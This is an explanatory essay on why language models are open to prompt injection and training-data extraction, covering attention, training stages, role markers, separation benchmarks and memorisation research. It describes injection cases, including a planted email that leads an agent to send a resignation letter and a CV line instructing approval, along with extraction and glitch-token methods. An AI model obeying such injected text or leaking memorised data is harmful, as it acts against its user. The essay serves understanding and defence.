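# Why language models are exploitable: the roles of architecture, next-token prediction and instruction tuning

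## How language models are built and attacked

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. So do agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as reading email, opening web pages or running code. Security researchers keep finding the same two weaknesses in these models. A model will sometimes follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email or web page it was only supposed to read. It will also sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word, including passages nobody meant it to reveal.

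People disagree about where these weaknesses come from. Some blame the design of the network, some blame a particular stage of its training, and some think the main mistake is giving a model access to someone's email. These views all concern how developers build and use models, so it helps to know those basics first.

### From text to a prediction

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss, two downloadable models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is token 17 both times, and token 220 is a space on its own.

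These numbers are only labels. The full stop is number 13 and the digit 2 is number 17, but having close numbers doesn't make their meanings similar. So the model looks up each token's number in a table that holds a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for every vocabulary entry. Training sets the values in the table, and tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The model also encodes each token's position, since word order matters.

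The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, and its central operation is attention, which lets information move from one token to another. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j from the start of the text up to i itself. The score is

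s(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is their length. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Then it adds up the value vectors in those proportions and mixes the result into token i's vector. In "Dana moved the meeting, so thank her", a high weight from "her" to "Dana" is how the later word picks up whom it refers to.

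Since an exponential is never zero, every earlier token within a layer's reach has some influence, however small. Some models restrict certain layers to recent text, but other layers still cover all of the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The tokens the model processes at each step are its context. In a standard model, the calculation doesn't include who wrote a token unless somebody adds that information as more tokens.

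### The stages of training

A new model's weights, the numbers that fix what its layers compute, start as random values. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting them. Software feeds the model a huge collection of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero if the model gave the right token almost full probability and large if it gave it almost none. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, which is the only objective of pretraining. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, describe the result as task-agnostic, because nobody labels the text or specifies what the model is for.

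A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it makes a poor assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model from around 2020 that, when asked "What is 1+1?", may respond with "What is 2+2?". This is a sensible continuation, since many documents contain lists of sums.

Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses, using far less text than pretraining. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but developers normally penalize its errors only on the tokens of the response, as Ye and colleagues note. It therefore learns to answer requests but is not trained to write them.

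Instruction tuning is the first stage of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. In preference training, people rank or label the model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is how many models learn to write out long reasoning before they respond.

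Some post-training teaches models which instructions to follow. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey users and developers, except in certain categories of request that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It also trains them to rank conflicting instructions by source, with the system's first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools last.

Very few organisations can pay for pretraining, so most tune a model that someone else trained. Debar and colleagues worry that these organisations often can't tell what data or tuning went into the model before they received it. A company can therefore sell a product with a weakness that was already in the model it started from.

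### How software assembles a prompt

Suppose Maria types one sentence asking an email assistant to summarise the latest message from her colleague Dana. The model receives a much longer text as a single unbroken sequence of tokens.

In the format that OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, for example, every message opens with a reserved token, a single vocabulary entry set aside for control purposes (number 200006). A short header then names the role in ordinary text. Another reserved token marks where the content begins, and a third closes the message. The opening token and header together form the role marker, which indicates whether the text after it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model.

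For Maria's request, the software starts with a system message containing the date and some settings. Next comes a developer message from the company that built the assistant, with instructions about tone and descriptions of the available tools, such as one for fetching emails and one for sending them. Maria's sentence follows as a user message. The software then writes the opening of an assistant message, and the model completes it by predicting the rest.

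The model can't fetch anything itself. It generates some reasoning and then a request for the fetching tool, which ends in a reserved token. The software stops generation at that token, gets Dana's email and adds it to the sequence as a new message, with the tool's name in the header. It then opens another assistant message and runs the model on the whole sequence: the settings, the company's instructions, Maria's sentence, the model's earlier reasoning, its tool request and Dana's email. The model then generates the summary.

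By that point, Dana's words and Maria's words are in the same sequence, and attention can draw on both. The markers are the only explicit sign of who wrote what. Properly built software splits a typed imitation of a marker into several ordinary tokens instead of producing the reserved token, so Dana can't easily forge one, but she can still write a sentence that sounds like Maria.

Nobody really planned the system of role labels that chat models use. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, people who wanted answers from a base model typed "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it. This worked because the pretraining data contained plenty of dialogue, where the text after "Assistant:" is normally a reply. With ChatGPT in 2022, the typed labels became tags that software inserts and users can't edit. A few months later, OpenAI let outside developers build on the same model,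 but required them to send a list of messages instead of plain text. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* notes that the model still received these messages as one sequence of tokens. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had newly trained the model on special tokens that separate the parts of that sequence. Developers later added a role for tools and another for private reasoning, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

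### Two ways to fail

In a prompt injection, a model follows text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarize an email from Dana, and the email includes a line asking that any summary rhyme. The assistant writes a poem. The poem is harmless, but Maria didn't ask for verse, and Dana has no authority to instruct Maria's assistant. If Maria had said "do whatever Dana's email asks", the poem would be correct, even though the email is the same. The error therefore can't be identified from the email alone, because it depends on who has authority over the assistant. The assistant lacks instruction-data separation, which means carrying out text given as an instruction but not the same text given as data. Researchers have ways of measuring this property.

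A prompt injection is indirect when the injected text sits in a document, web page or tool result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. Email is a common test case because anyone can email a stranger. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) came out of a public competition in which contestants played an attacker who sends one email to the user of a simulated assistant. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter.

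The other failure involves what a model stored in training. Memorisation means that a model assigns unusually high probability to a particular passage because it was trained on it. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. For example, a model given the words "Four score and seven years ago" will very likely continue with the rest of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. This is harmless and most users would want it, but a model can reproduce other kinds of text in the same way. Debar and colleagues consider it extremely likely that the training data contain privacy-sensitive material, and they list getting a model to disclose it among the aims of attackers.

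The word "because" in that definition excludes two cases. A model gives high probability to "98, 99, 100" whether or not that exact string was in its training text, since the sequence can be continued by counting. The assistant's quoting Dana's email back to Maria isn't memorisation either, since the model is copying the email from its context.

Both failures are easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get an answer that the model's training leads it to refuse. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection in 2022, complained that people kept misusing his term. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection needs an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety filters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise reserves the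 term for attacks by a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. The user is the victim in the email case, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection partly overlap. A user who disguises a message as the developer's instructions wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse, but is also borrowing the developer's authority, and Ye and colleagues count that as prompt injection. A user who argues with the model until it complies is only jailbreaking. Evidence about this second kind of user does little to explain why a model obeys Dana's email.

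### What it takes to call a stage the cause

Saying that a stage caused a weakness means claiming that the weakness would have been absent or smaller if the stage had gone differently. There are three ways to test this claim.

1. Does the weakness exist before the stage?
2. Does it change when developers alter the stage?
3. Does it vanish when they replace the stage with something else that does the same job?

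For the first test, researchers can compare a base model with the tuned model that developers made from it. If the base model already recites a passage, tuning didn't put the passage there. This comparison is harder for injection, because a base model doesn't obey anybody in the ordinary sense. Researchers have to decide what would count as obeying for a program that only continues text before they can ask whether it obeys the email more than it obeys Maria.

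The second test is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. For example, developers could delete repeated copies of documents before pretraining, or add tuning examples in which an email contains a command and the good response ignores it. If the failure rate changes, the stage influences the weakness, but the weakness didn't necessarily start there, because a change at one stage can reduce a weakness that came from another.

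Replacement is the most convincing of the three and also the most expensive, since changing the architecture or training objective requires training a new model. It can also mislead, because a model too weak to follow any instruction won't follow an injected one either. The result counts only if the new model can still do the assistant's work.

More than one stage can pass, just as a fire needs both a spark and fuel. The answer also depends on what counts as the weakness. Without its sending tool, Maria's assistant may obey Dana's email just as readily, but it can no longer mail anything to a stranger. Removing the tool fixes the worst of the problem for someone concerned about damage, but changes nothing for someone concerned about obedience.

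Five views compete over the cause:

- The architecture view holds that injection works because instructions and data enter the model as one stream of tokens, and the network puts all of them through the same arithmetic.
- On the pretraining view, the objective itself is to blame, because a model that stores a passage predicts it better.
- The instruction-tuning view is that developers teach models to obey requests without properly teaching them to check where a request comes from.
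- According to the training-data view, the weak point is that models learn from public text, which strangers can write and which nobody can inspect in full.
- The deployment view puts the fault with the people who give an unreliable program access to secrets and to tools that can do damage.

One person can hold several of these views at once. David C takes the architecture view when he writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and for that reason his practical advice is mostly about deployment. He recommends assuming that the model can be fooled and limiting what it can do.

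## The architecture argument: commands and data share one stream

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. In both, somebody supplies data and a computer carries it out as a command. Developers have a complete fix for SQL injection, but David C thinks they may never fully mitigate prompt injection, because of how language models work. He wrote his December 2025 post to warn security professionals against assuming that the same kind of fix will work for both.

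### How databases solved the problem

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A carelessly written program pastes what the customer typed between two quotation marks in a command and sends the result to the database. In SQL, the closing quotation mark is the same character as an apostrophe, so when a customer types O'Brien, the database reads the name as "O" and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and the customer gets an error message. An attacker can do this deliberately, by typing a quotation mark and then a command of his own.

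A parameterised query closes the gap by keeping the command and the surname apart:

1. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname will go.
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do, which is to search the orders for a surname that it will receive later.
3. The program sends the surname as a separate value.
4. The database compares this value with the surnames it has stored.

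The database parses the command before it receives the surname. It never parses the surname, so nothing the customer types can change the command. O'Brien still gets her orders, and if an attacker types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname. The programmer doesn't need to anticipate any particular attack.

Processors have a similar protection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that a processor checks the permissions for a region of memory rather than guessing from the bytes there whether they are a program.

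The same trick would not work for Maria's email assistant. The software could send the model "Summarise this email" with a placeholder and supply Dana's email separately, but the model has no step in which it parses the instruction and settles on an operation. The instruction takes effect only as the model computes each token of the summary, which also requires the email.

The attention calculation makes this concrete. In the weighted sum that updates position i, let v(j) be token j's value vector and a(i,j) its weight. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum according to where the tokens came from:

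update(i) = Σ a(i,j) v(j) over trusted tokens + Σ a(i,j) v(j) over untrusted tokens.

The layer computes the value vectors the same way in both sums, then adds everything into one vector. Nothing in this arithmetic lets facts through from Dana's tokens while blocking orders. Forcing the second sum to zero everywhere would stop the injection, but the model would then have no information from the email to summarise.

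The model writes the summary at positions after both Maria's request and Dana's email, so both texts are inputs to it. Attention in these models never covers later positions, so the email can't alter the vectors that the model already computed for the request. This is a bit like the second step of a parameterised query, but it doesn't stop the email from influencing the summary.

SQL's grammar determines what counts as a command, but an English sentence can be an instruction to one reader and information to another. If Dana writes "please confirm by Friday", a good summary should mention her request to Maria. Removing every request from the email would leave out what Maria most needs to know. David C warns that blocking suspicious phrases doesn't work well either, because attackers can reword a command in endless ways.

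### The confusable deputy and the telephone whistle

David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a printing service that can read every file on a shared computer might print a private file for a user who isn't allowed to open it. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions before it reads the file.

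Maria's assistant is also a deputy, since it can send email as Maria, which Dana can't do. But the printing service can identify which user made a request, while the assistant's model generates a request to send an email through a calculation that has mixed Maria's words with Dana's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and suggests that one may be the wrong tool where developers can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had secured them, and he worries that developers are now adding generative AI to their products in much the same way.

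The telephone network once had a version of this flaw, because the tones that controlled its switches travelled along the same path as callers' voices. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how, in the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. A toy whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced that tone. AT&T could block individual tricks by changing the tones or trying to keep them secret, but this did not stop the whole class of attacks. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed the flaw by carrying the control signals on a separate channel, so sounds made by callers could no longer control the switches.

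Schneier thinks language models mix commands and data as the old telephone network did, but that the problem is harder to fix in their case. A telephone switch can connect a call without processing what the callers say. People want the text they give a language model to change what it does, because that lets them set it a new task without writing a program. Mixing commands and data makes injection possible, but it is also a large part of what makes the models useful.

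### Measuring separation

These arguments show that a model has no built-in barrier between instructions and data, but they don't tell us how often it confuses the two. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, which returns a probability for every possible output. They then add a probe x, which is a short extra request, either to the instruction or to the data. The separation score is

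sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text, D measures how different the two sets of output probabilities are, and E takes the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. An ideal model carries out the probe when it is part of the instruction and treats it as mere text when it is part of the data. Its outputs differ greatly between the two cases, so its score is high.

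Zverev and colleagues also consider a model that simply joins its two inputs. Both cases then produce the same string, s + x + d, so the score is zero. If software gave Maria's assistant a single run of text with no role markers, no amount of training could make the model respond differently to identical inputs. Chat models avoid this result only because the software puts markers between the messages.

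Nobody can compute this score directly, since the set of possible outputs is far too large and many companies don't disclose their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues instead look for one telltale word, which they call a witness. In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The witness is "murder". A model that answers the probe will almost certainly use this word, and a model that only judges the statement almost certainly won't. The empirical score is

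score = (items where the witness appears only when the probe is in the instruction) / (all items where it appears when the probe is in the instruction).

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 items. When the probe is in the instruction, the model follows it in 900 of them. When the researcher moves the probe into the data, the model ignores it in 630 of those 900 items, so the score is 630/900 = 0.70. In the other 270 items, the model followed the probe in both places, which is the failure that matters for injection. The score leaves out the 100 items in which the model didn't follow the probe even in the instruction. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report utility, the share of all items in which the model follows the probe in the instruction, which is 900/1,000 = 0.90 here. Without utility, a model that could hardly follow any instructions might look very secure.

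Their dataset is called SEP, for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", and has 9,160 items. They wrote 30 kinds of task and 100 pairs of probes and witnesses by hand, and used GPT-4 to generate the more specific tasks and the data. They put the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, and tested nine models that were current in 2024. They then tried to improve the scores with better-worded prompts and with further training. These are some of the results, in percent:

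| Model | Separation: plain | Separation: best prompt | Separation: further training | Utility: plain | Utility: best prompt | Utility: further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
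| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

The plain scores are low, and more capable models often did worse. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 percent, well above GPT-4. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the smaller models ignored the probe because they struggled to do two tasks at once, while the larger ones did both. If that's right, the smaller models' higher scores reflect limited ability rather than recognition that the probe was data.

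However, the plain scores probably exaggerate the problem. Developers train chat models to do what the user message asks, and this test put the data in the user message, so a model that answered the question about crows was in one sense doing what it was trained to do. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this, and it's one reason they tried prompts that spelled out which text was data.

Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 percent. The network was the same, and instructions and data still shared one stream, so the shared stream can't explain the difference between the two scores. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, though, because it had generated much of the dataset. Even with the better prompt, it still obeyed probes in the data in hundreds of cases.

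Further training raised separation to a similar level in the open models, but also made them worse at carrying out probes they were supposed to obey. Zverev and colleagues guessed that a real solution would need something new, perhaps in the architecture. They added that experiments like theirs can't prove that existing techniques will never work.

Later work has shown that training can do better than this, even against much stronger attacks. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used SEP to test Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open model, against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. A second model trains to break the first and gets ten attempts at each item. This attack succeeded on 97.9 percent of items against the undefended model and 94.0 percent against a version with the best earlier training defence.

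Peng and colleagues trained the model on about 19,000 examples built from a public instruction-tuning dataset, with injections inserted into the data that accompanied the requests. A frozen copy of the original model, given the same input without the injection, scored each token of the response. This taught the model to answer as if the injection weren't there. The attack success rate fell to 9.0 percent, and the model's usefulness fell by at most a few percentage points. They also found that matching the witness word was an unreliable sign of a successful attack, so they had two language models judge each match. The scores from 2024 are therefore somewhat rough.

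### Can a model learn to respect the markers?

Role markers are part of the input, so the model processes them too. The word "send" starts with the same vector in Dana's email as in Maria's request, but attention can add information from the marker in front of each message. After a few layers, the two vectors can be quite different. Training determines whether they differ in a way that affects what the model does.

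David C is aware of this. He describes training and marking as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. This is true, but the lack of a built-in distinction doesn't by itself show that models can't learn one. The architecture doesn't inherently distinguish French from English either, and models learn to tell them apart very well.

Pant and colleagues claim to prove something stronger, namely that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible inside a model of this kind. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

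error = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for instance, even the best possible guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time. The error reaches zero only if the vectors never overlap.

The vectors for system and user text clearly overlap at the start, since the word "the" gets the same vector no matter who wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume the more important point, that they still overlap after the layers have mixed in the role markers. In support, they measured a different kind of distance, between system prompts and ordinary users' messages, in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer they measured. But the prompts and messages also differed in topic and style, so the result doesn't show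 whether the model can distinguish the same sentence under two different markers. When they tried five attacks on this model and another, both models refused every time, although the wording of their answers often changed.

The theorem is also about a slightly different property from the one Maria needs. A model has the theorem's property if its decisions about tools and refusals stay the same when somebody rewords the untrusted text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed every command in Dana's emails, however she phrased it, would have this property.

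One part of the proof is correct. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of injections, and attackers can always write new ones, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the next email. But the same limit applies to everything a model learns. Training on a finite number of sums doesn't guarantee that a model will get the next one right, and this doesn't mean that models can't learn to add.

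Bhattarai and Vu reach a similar result but are more careful about its limits. Their definition of separating commands from data requires that a trusted component outside the model labels each piece of text, that attackers can't change the label, and that text labelled as data can never trigger a command. They argue that training alone can't provide this separation, but say their theorem doesn't mean that every system will be compromised or that training is useless.

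Both papers rely partly on the idea that attackers can forge role markers, because markers are tokens too. Properly built software makes forgery difficult, but nothing forces the model to act on even a genuine marker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes role labels as useful but not "a hard security boundary".

Security engineers care about guarantees because attackers can keep trying. If each malicious email has an independent 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Against a parameterised query, the chance is zero however many times the attacker tries. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a design fault, and it would remain even if training made failures rare. But saying that models lack this guarantee is a weaker claim than saying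 they can't learn to separate instructions from data, and the results from Peng and colleagues suggest that they largely can.

Schneier's view seems to have softened a little. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay from January 2026, he and Barath Raghavan still call the problem unsolvable with today's models, but they add that nobody knows how much of it is inherent to how language models work and how much comes from how developers train them. The direct way to find out is to change the architecture and see what happens. Researchers have done this with ASIDE, which gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors from the first layer.

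### Vocabulary entries that the model hardly saw

A second, smaller weakness of the design comes from the tokenizer. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text, so it can include tokens that rarely or never appear in the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically making up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. A model that receives one, such as the well-known " SolidGoldMagikarp", may produce nonsense or be unable to repeat it. The main cause seems to be the mismatch between the two sets of text. GPT-J, which reused an older model's tokenizer, had 200 confirmed cases among 999 suspected tokens, while GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's own training data, had 10 among 993. Current models still have the problem. *GlitchPatch*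 (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B fails at least one of three tests on 11.86 percent of its vocabulary. The tests are repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. They are broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the problem has grown. Across ten models, Tang and colleagues fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens by replacing each one with smaller tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use under-trained tokens to get around a model's safeguards. Such tokens do little to explain ordinary prompt injection, however, since Dana can write her instructions in common English words.

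## The pretraining argument: next-token prediction rewards storing text

A transformer with random weights can't recite the Gettysburg Address. Any passage a model can recite must have come from its training, and according to the pretraining argument, the model stores such passages because it is trained to predict the next token. This objective also teaches the model to continue whatever pattern its context contains, which may help explain prompt injection.

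### What storing a phone number saves

The penalty in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = − Σ log₂ p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)),

where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T, x(t) is the token that actually comes at that position, and p is the probability the model gave it after processing the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits.

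Suppose the training data include Dana's phone number, which is ten random digits, each one token. A model that has learned only that a digit comes next gives each possible digit a probability of 1/10. Its loss is then log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit, or 33.2 bits for the whole number. A model that has stored the number might give each correct digit a probability of 0.999, for a total loss of about 0.014 bits. Grammar and general knowledge lower the loss on most text, but they don't help predict random digits, so the model can remove those 33 bits only by storing the number. Any other objective that rewards exact prediction would similarly reward storage, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting text from left to right.

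Storing the number reduces the penalty each time the number recurs. If it appears at the bottom of 1,000 of Dana's emails, storing it reduces the total penalty by about 33,000 bits. If the model processes the number only once during training, storing it doesn't reduce the penalty, because the software computes the penalty before it adjusts the weights. The model may still store part of the number, because the adjustments tend to make text the model has just processed more probable.

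Later training updates can undo this. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied the process in Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many points in training. Updates from other text tended to overwrite memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the data, and repetition seemed necessary to keep restoring them. Memorised passages with five occurrences or fewer were mostly unaffected. This explanation is still tentative because the study covered only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the updates instead of replaying the original training.

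### Why rare examples can be worth storing

A lower loss on training text doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting new text. The standard theory of machine learning treated memorisation as a failure to generalise, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that some memorisation is necessary for the best possible accuracy on new data.

His argument concerns classifiers, programs that attach a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Bird photographs come in many kinds, depending on species, angle and background. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Many kinds will therefore appear exactly once in a training set of n photographs.

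A classifier's training data might include one photograph of a strange-looking bird. Storing its label will help if that kind of bird makes up about one in n of all photographs, because the classifier then has a good chance of being shown another, but the label will almost certainly never matter if the kind makes up one in a billion. Nobody can tell from one photograph which case it is, so the classifier must store the label in both cases to benefit in the first.

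Feldman turns this into an inequality:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen training examples that the classifier gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. His numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A classifier that guesses the labels of these examples from ten equally common labels gets 90 percent of them wrong. This raises its error about 7 percentage points (0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47) above the lowest possible error, which is about 15 percent.

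The result assumes that a good share of the data belongs to kinds with frequencies near 1/n, and that the learner does not know in advance which kinds those are. It also assumes that one kind's label is hard to work out from the others, and that getting one example right helps with other examples of the same kind.

There is some evidence that real data are like this. Training methods that provably limit what a model can memorise about any one example tend to reduce accuracy. In results that Feldman cites, a model trained this way scored 82.7 percent on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, while one trained normally scored 92.8 percent. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test Feldman's theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the result as support for it. *Memorizing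 Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that storing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

Next-token prediction is a kind of classification with tokens as the labels, so the argument extends naturally to single tokens. A model trained on one sentence about an obscure poet's birthplace benefits from storing the place, since a later text may mention it. This justifies storing the birthplace but not the paragraph around it, and Feldman makes clear that his theorem covers only labels.

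For whole examples, he cites *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), in which Brown, Bun and colleagues used a next-symbol prediction task as a simplified version of language modelling. They proved that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy on this task must store most of the information in entire training examples, even though most of it is irrelevant to the task. However, they constructed the task themselves, and according to the 2025 survey, it is unclear whether such results extend to more typical datasets.

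The argument doesn't extend to a detail like Dana's phone number when it has appeared only once. Storing the number doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. It helps only if the same number appears again, and one occurrence isn't enough to predict whether it will.

### How much a model can store

A model has a fixed number of weights, so it can't store everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a model's loss on one falls below 704 bits, the model must have stored the difference. They added up these differences over the whole dataset and tried larger datasets until the total stopped rising, at about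 3.6 bits per weight.

This is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The estimate also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels instead of random sequences, which gave about 0.78 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used models with at most 20 million parameters for their measurement, while current models have billions.

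If 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is roughly two thousand times that capacity. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't have stored most of its training data word for word. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough to store more than 800 million random ten-digit numbers. The capacity limit is therefore much stronger evidence against the model having memorized an average web page than against it having memorized a particular phone number.

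### Getting a passage out

How easily a memorised passage comes out depends on its probability. For a continuation y of L tokens,

P(y | prompt) = p(y(1) | prompt) × p(y(2) | prompt, y(1)) × … × p(y(L) | prompt, y(1), …, y(L−1)).

The loss on the continuation is the negative logarithm of this product, so training that lowers the loss on a passage also makes the passage easier to extract. Small differences per token compound over a long passage. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61 and comes out in most attempts. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about one success in 194 samples. An attacker needs about 580 samples for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and software can easily collect that many.

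Early studies used a simpler definition. They called a string extractable if some prompt made the model produce it exactly, according to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024). Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced it in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), when they attacked GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. OpenAI hadn't released the training data but had collected it from public sources, so the researchers could check whether a suspicious passage appeared in those sources.

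They first generated text, ranked the samples by the probability the model assigned them, and checked the top ones. This confirmed only nine memorised samples, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). They found many more by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web pages and comparing its probabilities with those of smaller versions of the model. A passage that only the largest version predicts well is more likely to be memorised than merely easy to guess. Brown and colleagues write that researchers had by then found large verbatim chunks of text in such models, including phone numbers and addresses.

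*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that recitation becomes more common as the model gets larger, as a passage is repeated more often in the training data, and as the prompt contains more tokens. Each relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in a given factor added roughly the same amount to the rate of recitation. The training loss would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, because a larger model has more room to store text, storing a passage reduces the loss more when the passage appears more often, and a longer prompt rules out other passages that start the same way.

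The effects of prompt length and model size on memorisation were less consistent across different families of models. *Shared Path* (2025) later found similar effects in multilingual models, though its largest mT5 model broke the pattern by memorising less. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could extract gigabytes of training text from open models such as Pythia, and that post-training hadn't removed memorised text from ChatGPT.

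### Memorised or merely predictable?

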